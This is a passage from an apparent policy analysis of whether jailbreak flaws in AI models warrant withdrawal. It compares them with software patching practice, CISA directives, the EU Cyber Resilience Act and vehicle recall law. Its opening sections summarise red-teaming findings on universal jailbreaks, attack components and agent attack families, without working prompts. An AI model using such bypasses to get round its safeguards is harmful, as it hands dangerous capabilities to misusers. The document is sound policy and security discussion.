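Another reason a model is harder to repair than a program is that its vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this is because data shapes a machine-learning model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes ordinary software. There is no line in the model that makes it help with a particular request when the user phrases it a certain way, so nobody can delete it. The developer has to train the model or its classifiers on examples and hope that the training carries over to the right similar cases.

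How far the lesson extends depends on what the developer targets. The easiest target is the exact wording of an attack. Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to fail when copied word for word, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. The researchers rewrote the prompts around the same underlying mechanism, and many of the rewritten versions worked on two of the four models. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 targeted the behaviour in Amazon's report, which was broader than exact wording but still a single technique.

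Repairs can also target the reason a whole group of attacks succeeds. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorted attacks on AI agents into seven families, each with a shared reason for success, and designed one patch for each family. The patches cut the attackers' success rate by 36 percentage points on average. Even after patching, however, attacks from two families succeeded about 33 points more often than attacks from the other five.

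Progress in one area may not carry over to another. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

These results can also be read more hopefully. FAR.AI's 100 million possible attacks came from only 67 components, so a developer has far less to do if it repairs mechanisms than if it blocks prompts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) formalizes this idea by grouping attacks into "patch regions", each of which a single repair can clear. If each round of testing finds an attack from a given region with probability at least η, and the resulting patch clears the whole region with probability at least *r*, the region takes on average at most 1/(η*r*) rounds to clear. For example,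 the average is at most 20 rounds if η is 10% and *r* is 50%. If the number of regions is finite, patching eventually finishes, so the second premise is false in the long run.

Developers keep adding tools and replacing their models, and each change can make new attacks possible, which undermines the assumption of a fixed set of attacks. Still, repairs accumulate. Timm and colleagues say that more than a year of work on layered defences went into the two models that held, and that these defences are much more robust than their predecessors. The second premise is true as stated, since no repair so far has prevented another flaw from being found, but the next flaw may take longer and cost more to find.

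Repairs also have side effects, which limit how broad a patch can be. Cybersecurity is a hard case because, as thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6*, attack and defence involve much of the same work. The UK institute notes that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without hurting legitimate users, and biological misuse is probably easier to guard against partly for this reason. *PatchBench* (2026) provides a set of confirmed jailbreak failures so that anyone who patches a model's internal workings can measure what else changed nearby. A code fix can break other features too, but programmers have had decades to develop tests for that.

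### How much of the time would a model be available?

If flaws keep turning up, the effect of an any-flaw rule depends on two averages: how long a model runs before a finding takes it down, and how long it stays down. The share of time in service is the first divided by the sum of the two. As an illustration, take 30 days up and 18 days down per finding:

30 / (30 + 18) = 62.5%

The 18 days are the length of Fable 5's outage, part of which was spent on negotiation rather than repair. The 30 days between findings are invented, and the result depends heavily on that number. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguard within two days of launch. If a model were up for two days and then down for 18, it would be in service 10% of the time. With 30 days between findings and one day to build and test each fix, it would be in service 97% of the time.

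"Halt" is therefore too strong a word if flaws are rarely found or quickly repaired, but nearly accurate if they are found often and repaired slowly. It may even be exactly right, because a regulator who withdraws a model for any flaw could hardly allow a developer to release one with a flaw that testers had already demonstrated. The UK institute had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch. Under a consistent any-flaw rule, Anthropic would have had to fix that jailbreak before releasing the model, then the next one, and so on.

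The calculation covers one model at a time, but customers may use several, so it matters here too whether outages are independent. If two rival models are each out of service 37.5% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are down together about 14% of the time, which a customer with accounts at both companies could tolerate more easily. If the same jailbreaks work on both, the outages coincide and the customer has no alternative for the full 37.5%. FAR.AI found that some of its attack components worked across several models while others did not, so the actual overlap is probably somewhere in between.

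### Did anyone ask for perfection?

One reply to Anthropic is that the government never demanded a flawless model. David Sacks maintains that officials let the company choose between fixing the flaw and taking the model down. If so, Anthropic may have argued against a rule that nobody had proposed. The written order gave no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell what standard the government had in mind.

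Much depends on whether the deadline leaves time for a fix. If a developer has three weeks to fix a flaw and can do it in two, the product never leaves the market and the argument does not apply. With only the 90 minutes that Anthropic's side described, the developer has no real choice but to withdraw the product, and setting such a deadline for every jailbreak would amount to requiring withdrawal for any flaw. If officials later insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, as the press reported, the government did for a time ask for perfection.

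A second objection is that a failed safeguard is worse than an ordinary bug. When a word processor crashes, somebody loses an afternoon's work. FAR.AI describes safeguards as the main barrier between a leading model's most dangerous abilities and a person who wants to misuse them. The UK institute's universal jailbreaks extracted answers almost as good as those of a model without safeguards, so a failed safeguard can remove nearly the whole barrier.

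This is correct, and it is a good reason to treat some jailbreaks as emergencies. But it is an argument about severity, which an any-flaw rule ignores. It does not justify withdrawing a model over a bypass that yields only what competing models will do for anyone who asks. A bypass also does not necessarily defeat every defence. Anthropic says it tried to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and that it keeps customer data for 30 days so that it can detect and stop attacks that get through. This monitoring may well work, but the company's statement contains no figures for how much it catches.

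Other critics would agree with Anthropic that the standard would halt new releases, but they would welcome the halt because they think developers cannot yet make these models safe enough. The company treats a halt as obviously unacceptable. But a standard is not wrong just because nobody can meet it. If engineers could not build a lift that reliably stayed up, nobody would relax the safety rules to allow lifts.

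Anthropic's argument doesn't resolve this without the further premise that the benefits of some imperfect models outweigh the harm their flaws will do. OpenAI offers evidence of that kind for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests of its own product, the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, which suggests that wide access should help defenders more than attackers. The UK institute makes a more modest case for imperfect safeguards. It argues that they will not prevent all misuse, but that strong ones on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and common, giving defenders time they can use.

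Even a person who wants a halt should hesitate to pursue it through an any-flaw rule, because the rule would withdraw a model whenever someone found a flaw, regardless of how dangerous the model was. A very capable model that few outsiders had examined could stay on the market for months, while a weaker one that thousands of people had tested would be withdrawn within days.

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could do the same things without a jailbreak. The last objection is that if every company's product has a flaw, perhaps none of them should be on sale. A flammable material is a bigger problem when every manufacturer in an industry uses it.

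When other models have the same ability, removing one does little to protect the public, because an attacker can use another. This does not establish that the risk is acceptable, and if the shared ability were truly dangerous, the same evidence would justify acting against all of the models. In the Amazon case, the shared ability was finding and repairing bugs, which defenders need every day, so the comparison with other models is a sound defense of Fable 5. It would not be a sound defense if the shared ability were helping to build a biological weapon.

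Developers also don't all have the same flaws to the same degree. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold, and argues that the defences that would close this gap are public and already in use at rival companies. A developer whose model can be broken by a $58 search cannot excuse itself by saying that perfect safeguards are impossible, since its competitors' imperfect safeguards withstood the same attacks.

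### Where the argument stops

Anthropic's argument defeats the any-flaw rule, at least for anyone who thinks some capable models should be on the market. But models could still be withdrawn for serious flaws, because the argument applies only if every finding triggers a removal. If only one finding in twenty were serious enough to trigger one, then with the same 30 days between findings and 18 days for a repair, a model would run for 600 days at a time and be in service 97% of the time.

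The one in twenty is also an invented number, and nobody can replace it with a real one until testers agree on what makes a jailbreak serious. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark that would measure a jailbreak's effects as well as whether it exists. The proportion would also differ between models. If a model had dangerous abilities and hundreds of universal jailbreaks that take little effort, most findings might be serious. A rule limited to serious flaws could then keep it off the market for a long time, and its developer could not use Anthropic's argument to object.

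## When does a software vulnerability lead to a patch, and when to withdrawal?

Withdrawing products only for serious flaws requires a way to tell which flaws are serious. Software companies and governments have worked on that problem for decades. They usually respond to a newly found vulnerability with a patch, while the product stays on sale and in use. Occasionally a government has ordered its own offices to stop using a product, or a company has held one back, but those cases differed from routine ones.

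### From private report to patch

Suppose a researcher finds that an accounting program opens its files to anyone who types in a very long password. By convention, the researcher tells the company privately and stays silent while it works on a repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure. In a first step known as triage, the company's security team tries to reproduce the problem, because some reports are mistaken and others describe a flaw the company already knows about.

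If the flaw is real, the team rates its severity, and programmers write and test a patch. The company then publishes the patch with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The advisory normally includes a CVE number, an identifier from a public list, so that everyone knows which flaw is meant. Users then have to install the patch.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if the company is working on a patch, so researchers set deadlines after which they will publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days. If the patch comes out in time, the team normally withholds the technical details for another 30 days while users install it. The company gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports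 between researchers and companies, allows 45 days by default.

When a company misses the deadline, the researcher publishes the flaw, but the product stays on the market. Customers can then protect themselves or change supplier, though attackers learn about the flaw too.

The timetable for Fable 5 was much shorter. The government issued its order a day after the treasury secretary heard about the jailbreak. A hosted model justifies a shorter deadline than installed software, but its provider still needs time to develop a fix.

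### What a severity score measures

Most companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. A score of 9 or more is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high and 4 to 6.9 is medium. The basic score combines the damage a flaw could do with how easily an attacker could use it. In version 3.1, which is still in wide use, the calculation for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable product is:

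impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean that an attacker can read data, change it or make the system unusable, respectively. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high. The other four values depend on where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires an account and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file.

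A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily use to gain full control, without an account or a victim's help, has an impact of 5.87 and an exploitability of 3.89, so its score is 9.8. If the attacker has to handle the machine in person, *AV* falls from 0.85 to 0.2 and the score falls to 6.8, although the possible damage is the same. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced these formulas with scores based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaw.

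The basic score leaves out whether anyone is using the flaw, whether a particular organisation has exposed the affected machine to the internet, and whether a fix exists. CVSS has optional measures for some of these factors, but the score in an advisory usually omits them. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) lists four flaws under attack in October 2026. One was only of medium severity and another scored 9.8, but US federal agencies had the same three days to fix all four because attackers were using them all.

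Attackers can also combine flaws. According to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026), attackers used three together to break into Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets employees reach their organisation's network from outside. One of the three works only for someone already logged in to the device, but another let the attackers skip the login, so a score for the first flaw alone understates the danger.

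Several newer measures are meant to fill these gaps, and Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) describes two. The EPSS score estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. LEV, which the US standards institute NIST has proposed, estimates the probability that they already have. These estimates help an organisation decide what to patch first, but they are weaker evidence than a confirmed attack.

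### The US list of flaws under attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. Under the original rules, federal civilian agencies had 14 days to deal with a flaw in the catalogue if its identification number was new, and six months if the number was older. CISA replaced those rules on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5.

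Under the new directive, as CISA (2026) announced, the deadline depends on four questions. Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would a successful attack give partial or total control? Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security software, explains how the answers translate into deadlines:

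| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a search for intruders | The flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Three days | The flaw is not yet in the catalogue, but outsiders can reach the system, automate the attack and take total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue |
| 60 days | An attacker could automate the attack, but would gain only partial control of a system that outsiders cannot reach |
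| Next scheduled upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

When CISA tried the system at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is limited evidence, but the results suggest that a severity rule can be strict without requiring urgent action on most flaws.

An agency can get a later deadline for patching a flaw by taking the affected system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The flaw remains, but fewer attackers can reach it.

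Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to meet the full timetable. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The law firm also notes that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch. Catalogue entries under the earlier rules were clearer. They typically included an instruction for agencies to apply the maker's mitigations, or to stop using the product if none were available.

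The catalogue applies to agencies as users of software. It does not require a company to stop selling anything, and private organisations can ignore it. Many organisations are slow to act even on flaws under attack. A Verizon study, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days.

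### Why federal agencies had to disconnect Ivanti devices

In January 2024, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in Connect Secure and a related product, Policy Secure. One let attackers get past the login, and the other let them run commands. Attackers had been using the flaws since at least December, and Ivanti had not yet released a patch.

On 19 January, CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal civilian agencies to apply Ivanti's temporary mitigation, run a tool that checked the devices for tampering, and remove any that attackers had already broken into. According to Duo, a security company, CISA's reasons included widespread exploitation by several groups, the number of agencies using the products and the likely consequences of a break-in. CISA called the situation an "unacceptable risk" in the directive, reproduced in FedRAMP's *CISA Emergency Directive 24-01* (2024), but it let agencies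 keep using devices that showed no sign of a break-in.

Over the next 12 days, the temporary measures became less reliable. Duo's *CISA* (2024) reports that Ivanti postponed its patches and discovered that attackers were using a third flaw. Some attackers had also found ways around the mitigation. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1*, issued on 31 January, added that intruders had hidden their traces well enough to make the checking tool less useful. It ordered agencies to disconnect every affected device by the end of Friday 2 February.

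CISA rarely orders federal agencies to disconnect a product. In December 2020, it told them to disconnect or power down SolarWinds Orion, a network-management program, after spies hid a back door in its updates. Paganini (2024), in *CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect Ivanti VPN instances by February 2*, is therefore not quite right to call the Ivanti order the first of its kind since CISA's founding.

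Ivanti released its first patches on the day of the disconnection order, so the lack of a patch was not the only reason for the order. A patch fixes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. Before reconnecting a device, an agency therefore had to reset it to its factory state, rebuild it with a supported version of the software, and replace its passwords, keys and certificates. CISA also told agencies to assume that attackers had compromised the accounts linked to the devices. CISA replaced these instructions on 9 February, according to FedRAMP's *Supplemental Direction v2* (2024).

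This was a suspension with published conditions for ending it, and each agency could start work on them immediately. It was also narrower than the Fable 5 order. CISA was directing the government's own use of the devices, so the government bore most of the inconvenience. Ivanti could keep selling the devices, and private customers could decide for themselves whether to use them.

Attackers combined three flaws to attack Ivanti's devices again in October 2026. SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list* reports that they had broken into a device with every available patch installed. In mid-October one of the flaws still had no patch, and Ivanti's checking tool could again miss an intrusion. Yet CISA told agencies to install patches and look for intruders, and neither SC Media nor Help Net Security mentions an order to disconnect the devices.

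The response was probably milder than in 2024 for two reasons. Ivanti had already patched the flaw that let outsiders past the login, so an agency could block the attack at its first step. The known damage was also smaller. Volexity, the security company that discovered the attack, had described one compromised device, while CISA had seen widespread break-ins in 2024. When the last repairs arrived, CISA set deadlines under the new system. It added two of the flaws to the catalogue on Friday 30 October and gave agencies three days for one and 14 days for the other.

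### Why Microsoft held back Recall

Companies sometimes hold back a product before anyone has attacked it. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers. Recall regularly saves pictures of the screen so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to offer a preview on all the new computers from 18 June.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont warned that an attacker could steal a person's entire Recall history with a few lines of code, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reverses Windows Recall* (2024). Microsoft first tried to fix the problem without changing the release date. On 7 June, it announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the search index and required users to prove their identity before seeing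 their history.

Criticism continued, and on 13 June Microsoft postponed the general preview and said volunteer testers would get Recall first. It expected this to take a few weeks. The testers received the feature on 22 November (Microsoft, *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2024), about five months after the original date.

Microsoft acted on foreseeable harm, since it had not yet released Recall and the feature had no victims. Recall would have gathered much of a person's digital life in one place, on a whole line of new computers. Waiting also had few drawbacks, because nobody depended on Recall yet and Microsoft could sell the computers without it.

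### What pushes the response beyond a patch

Set side by side, the cases point to a rough working rule:

| Case | Were attackers using the flaw? | How exposed were users? | Was there a workable mitigation? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti, 19 January 2024 | Yes, widely | Devices faced the internet | Yes, a temporary one | Apply it, and remove devices with intruders |
| Ivanti, 31 January 2024 | Yes, widely | Devices faced the internet | Attackers had found ways around it | Disconnect and rebuild |
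| Ivanti, October 2026 | Yes, with little known damage | Devices faced the internet | Yes, patches for two of the three flaws | Patch and look for intruders |
| Recall, June 2024 | No | A whole line of new computers would have had it | Microsoft was still adding protections | Postpone the release |

Exploitation, exposure and the lack of a working mitigation, rather than the mere existence of a flaw, push the response towards stopping use. The Ivanti devices were as exposed on 19 January 2024 as on 31 January, and attackers were already using the flaws. The main change between those dates was that the mitigation and the checking tool became less reliable.

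On the public evidence, Fable 5 met part of this rule. Anyone with an account could reach the model, and Anthropic had no repair ready on the day of the order. But nobody has published evidence that an attacker had used Amazon's technique. CISA's order to disconnect the Ivanti devices included its reasons, so agencies and outsiders could check them, while Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter.

The rule describes what people do, which may be too lenient. Customers who take 43 days to repair a flaw under attack are not being very cautious. Software companies have also had less reason than carmakers to stop a sale, because they have borne little legal liability for vulnerabilities.

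Waiting for proof of exploitation also means that some attacks succeed before anyone responds. In both Ivanti cases, attackers had broken in before the maker or its customers knew about the flaws. Organisations can often recover from such a break-in, though at great expense. But waiting would be reckless if a flaw's first use could kill thousands of people, as might happen if a jailbreak gave real help with a biological weapon. For harm on that scale, Microsoft's willingness to act on a foreseeable danger is a better precedent than relying on a catalogue of past attacks.

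### The American attempt to require software without known flaws

In July 2022, the US House of Representatives passed a version of the annual defence bill, H.R. 7900, that would have set a much stricter standard for software suppliers. Section 6722 would have required them to provide a software bill of materials, which lists all the components in a product, and to certify that every component was "free from all known vulnerabilities or defects" affecting the product's security.

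The clause covered contracts with the Department of Homeland Security, as IT Brew's *Industry groups push back against new rules for federal software vendors* (2022) reported. Because it was in a defence bill, some reports, including ITPro's *US government set to outlaw leaky software in the military*, wrongly said it covered military purchases. "Known" flaws were those listed in the US national vulnerability database or in a database kept by CISA, according to Flashpoint's *Department of Defense Software Requirements*.

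Supporters wanted to move responsibility from the users of software to its makers. PubKGroup reports that Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, compared the requirement with the rules for carmakers, who remain responsible for flaws throughout a vehicle's life. The comparison supports a duty to repair flaws more than a duty to certify that software has no known flaws, because a carmaker can be responsible for a faulty brake without promising that the car has no known faults.

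Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, objected that no software is free of vulnerabilities. A supporter of the measure, quoted by CyberScoop, did not think this excused companies from removing the flaws they knew about. The supporter had a point, because a duty to remove known flaws does not require perfection. But the duty can still be impractical, because a large program may contain hundreds of components from other developers, and a new database entry for any of them could make a certificate issued the day before false.

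The databases also contain mistakes. Vumetric's *The truth about that draft law banning Uncle Sam buying insecure software* (2022) mentions bugs wrongly recorded as security risks. A correctly recorded flaw may also be harmless in a particular product. If a program uses a component only to read dates, a flaw in the part that opens pictures may never matter. A supplier would still have had to deal with such an entry, perhaps taking time away from a more dangerous flaw.

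The draft did contain an exception that let the department buy software with listed flaws if the supplier disclosed them and included a plan to "mitigate, repair, or resolve" each one. This made the rule workable but changed its meaning. A supplier would apparently have had to certify that there were no known flaws and, in the same contract, list the known flaws and explain how it would fix them. In *Writing Good Legislation is Hard* (2022), Seifried, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief innovation officer, grants that the aim looks reasonable at first glance but criticises the drafting.

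Industry groups called the section "vague" and "internally inconsistent", and Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2022, according to FedScoop's *Software supply chain amendment omitted from NDAA text*. If passed, it would have governed what one department could buy, without removing any product from the general market.

### The European ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a similar-sounding standard for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to accounting programs. From 11 December 2027, makers may put such products on the market only if they are "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", under the European Parliament and Council's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act*.

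The words "known" and "exploitable" both narrow the rule. "Known" excludes flaws that nobody has found yet, so finding a flaw after sale does not mean the maker broke the rule at launch. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. This excludes flaws that work only in a laboratory or are in code the product never runs. The requirement also depends on the maker's assessment of the product's risks. *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a guide from the compliance company Sorena, concludes that products do not have to be free of all vulnerabilities.

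The maker must also deal with flaws that come to light later, without delay and in proportion to the risk, for as long as it supports the product. If it knows or has reason to believe that the product does not meet the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, "as appropriate". National authorities can order the same measures when a product poses a significant cybersecurity risk and does not comply with the Act. A maker that can promptly repair a flaw will therefore seldom need to withdraw the product.

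Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. Makers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The report goes through a single website to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale.

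Makers must submit a final report on an exploited vulnerability within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reporting rules therefore set no fixed date for the remedy itself, but they keep the authorities informed while the maker works on it. Makers must also tell affected users. A company that fails to report can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

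The 24-hour reporting deadline applies once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that makers generally do not have to report flaws found through good-faith research. If the same distinction applied to AI models, a finding like Amazon's would not by itself trigger the deadline.

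The European Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects national authorities to consult it. The guidance covers "substantial modification", a change large enough to bring an older product under the Act's full requirements. If ordinary security patches counted, a maker could face extra paperwork for fixing a flaw quickly. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says the final text reduces that risk. The coalition represents the industry and had lobbied for the change, but the public also benefits when makers have no reason to delay a patch.

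The Act would cover only some uses of a hosted AI model. It generally excludes standalone cloud services but includes remote computing that a connected product needs to function. The Act may therefore not cover a model that people open in a web browser, though it may cover the same model in the developer's own phone app.

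## When do regulators recall cars, medical devices, aircraft and consumer goods?

The three remedies in the Cyber Resilience Act, correction, withdrawal and recall, are older than software. Regulators have long used them for cars, pacemakers and toasters. In each field, a fault leads to compulsory action only when it passes a legal threshold, and lawmakers have worded the threshold differently for different products:

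| Products | Legal trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer goods | A defect, or a breach of a safety rule, creates a substantial risk of injury to the public | Usually the maker, by agreement with the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can also order action after a hearing |
| US vehicles | A defect poses an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident | The maker or the vehicle regulator, and a court if the maker refuses |
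| US medical devices | The device breaks the law that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces | Usually the maker, while the FDA grades the danger; the FDA can order a recall in the worst cases |
| Aircraft in the US | An unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| EU consumer goods | The product is not safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use | The maker or a national authority |

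None of these thresholds is numerical, so agencies and courts have had to work out what "substantial", "unreasonable" and "unsafe" mean, often after people had been hurt.

### Toasters, cots and connected ovens

Congress set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the commission's authority is broad but excludes many products that other federal agencies regulate.

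Under the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* section, a defect can create a substantial risk because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, or some other reason. A million lamps that give a painful shock might qualify because so many were sold, and a few hundred cots that can trap a baby's neck might qualify because the risk is so severe. Under the commission's rules, even one defective product can be enough if the possible injury is serious or likely. A few defective products that could hardly hurt anyone normally don't qualify.

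The duty to report a defect starts earlier than the duty to recall the product. Under the rules of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, manufacturers, importers and distributors must report any defect that *could* create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports that conclusion. The commission can then review the evidence before anyone has decided whether the product must be taken off the market.

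European law follows a similar order. A maker with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and tell consumers and the authorities. In a recall, it must normally let the owner choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The EU's general product-safety rules also cover security flaws that could let a malicious outsider make a product unsafe. An oven that a stranger can switch on over the internet may therefore be dangerous even though every part works as designed, but a flaw that only let the stranger read the owner's saved recipes would not make it dangerous.

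### How many failures make a defect?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, must show that a vehicle has a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk. Much of the law on both points comes from the government's cases against General Motors in the 1970s.

In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told regulators about an accident in which a wheel had failed on a General Motors pickup truck. The company had fitted 810,000 wheels of that type to about 200,000 trucks. The government gathered sworn statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, and a statistician projected that the government could have documented 1,503. General Motors blamed owners for overloading their trucks.

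In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle part is defective if it suffers a "significant number of failures" in normal operation. Normal operation includes the carelessness that a maker should expect from ordinary owners, but a maker can avoid this finding by proving that the failures came from gross abuse it could not have foreseen. Failures from ordinary ageing do not count either. The court rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures amounted to a defect whatever the cause, as well as General Motors' view that only failures in trucks used according to its instructions should count.

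The court took a "significant" number of failures to mean more than a trivial number, not necessarily a substantial percentage. It told judges to consider how often comparable parts fail and how much the part matters to safety. The court accepted the government's evidence as showing a significant number, although even the projected 1,503 failures were less than 0.2% of the wheels. It still sent the case back for trial because some owners had plainly carried far more than the trucks' rated weight.

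American vehicle law does not require a recall for every flaw. The D.C. Circuit held that manufacturers "are not required to design vehicles or components that never fail". Congress included the word "unreasonable" in the law so that regulators would balance safety against cost. Since 1974, manufacturers have also been able to ask for an exemption when a defect is inconsequential to safety.

The standard for recalling a car can be very strict when the possible harm is severe. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the faulty part was the pitman arm, which links a car's steering wheel to its front wheels. General Motors had sold six times as many replacement arms for its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs as for models of adjacent years. The company's expert predicted that failures in the 40,000 or so cars still on the road would cause one incapacitating injury and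 one lesser injury, with a less than 1% chance of a death. The trial judge considered this risk low enough to rule for the company. The appeals court reversed the ruling because arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver whose arm fails loses control of the car.

In another D.C. Circuit case that year, over carburettors that could start engine fires, the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries too many. It noted that a fire may break out where the driver cannot safely pull over.

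Judge Leventhal, who dissented in part in the Cadillac case, would have let the company try to prove that the arms broke only in harmless situations such as parking. He would also have presumed an unreasonable risk only from a systematic defect across a whole class of cars, not from the occasional "lemon" that any production line produces. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) quotes his words on systematic defects without mentioning that they come from a partial dissent.

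These cases gave the manufacturer a full hearing, but they could be slow. The Wheels dispute was still waiting for a trial in 1975, when the newest trucks were about ten years old. By then, Congress had allowed regulators to order a provisional warning to owners while a case was in progress. But a warning alone achieves little if the owner has to pay for the repair, and in 1974 Congress made the repair free. The D.C. Circuit cites a Senate report that put the response to recalls at 75% when the manufacturer paid, against 7.6% in one case where General Motors refused to.

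### A Jeep that strangers could steer

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a WIRED journalist was driving it on a highway. They got in through the entertainment system and cut the transmission from miles away. They had told the maker, Fiat Chrysler, about their work months earlier. The company had already published a software update, but owners had to install it themselves or ask a dealer to.

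Three days after WIRED published its article, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. It mailed owners a USB stick containing the update, and the mobile network blocked the route the researchers had used. The company said it knew of no injuries, had found no defect and was acting out of caution.

The repair was nearly the same before and after the recall, but the recall required the company to reach every owner, under a regulator's supervision. Owners could keep driving in the meantime, and the network block protected even those who never opened the envelope. No criminal was known to have used the flaw. But a stranger who can disable a moving car from another city can kill people, and the carburettor case had already established that regulators need not wait for a death before acting.

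NHTSA tried to turn this into a general test. In a draft bulletin of April 2016, NHTSA (2016) listed five factors for judging whether a vulnerability poses an unreasonable risk:

- how long ago somebody discovered it
- how much expertise an attacker needs
- how widely available knowledge of the system is
- how long the attacker's window of opportunity lasts
- whether the attack takes standard or highly specialised equipment

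All five concern the likelihood of an attack, and the regulator would also weigh the severity of the harm. The draft does not explain how the time since discovery should count. A long delay probably makes the risk worse, since more people will have learned of the flaw and the maker has had time to repair it. NHTSA thought a flaw that gave remote access to the brakes, steering or accelerator might require a recall even if no attack had been recorded.

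The final bulletin, published in September 2016, left out the five factors. Some commenters had asked for more review of software and security, so NHTSA postponed its cybersecurity guidance but maintained that the subject was still within its authority. NHTSA kept a broader principle from the draft, that once the cause of a software hazard is known, a defect exists whether or not anything has failed. It added that a maker's failure to provide secure updates may itself be a defect if it creates a safety risk.

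In the regulator's view, a vulnerability can therefore be a safety defect even if no one has exploited it, but the bulletin gives no detailed test for when it is one. The bulletin also has no legal force of its own, and a court could disagree with the regulator, although the 1970s cases make that less likely when an attacker could take control of the car.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk in medical devices

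The FDA sorts recalls of medical devices into three classes. In Class I, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, and cases where serious harm is only a remote possibility. In Class III, the device is unlikely to hurt anyone. A repair can count as a recall, and a maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health normally has to report this to the FDA.

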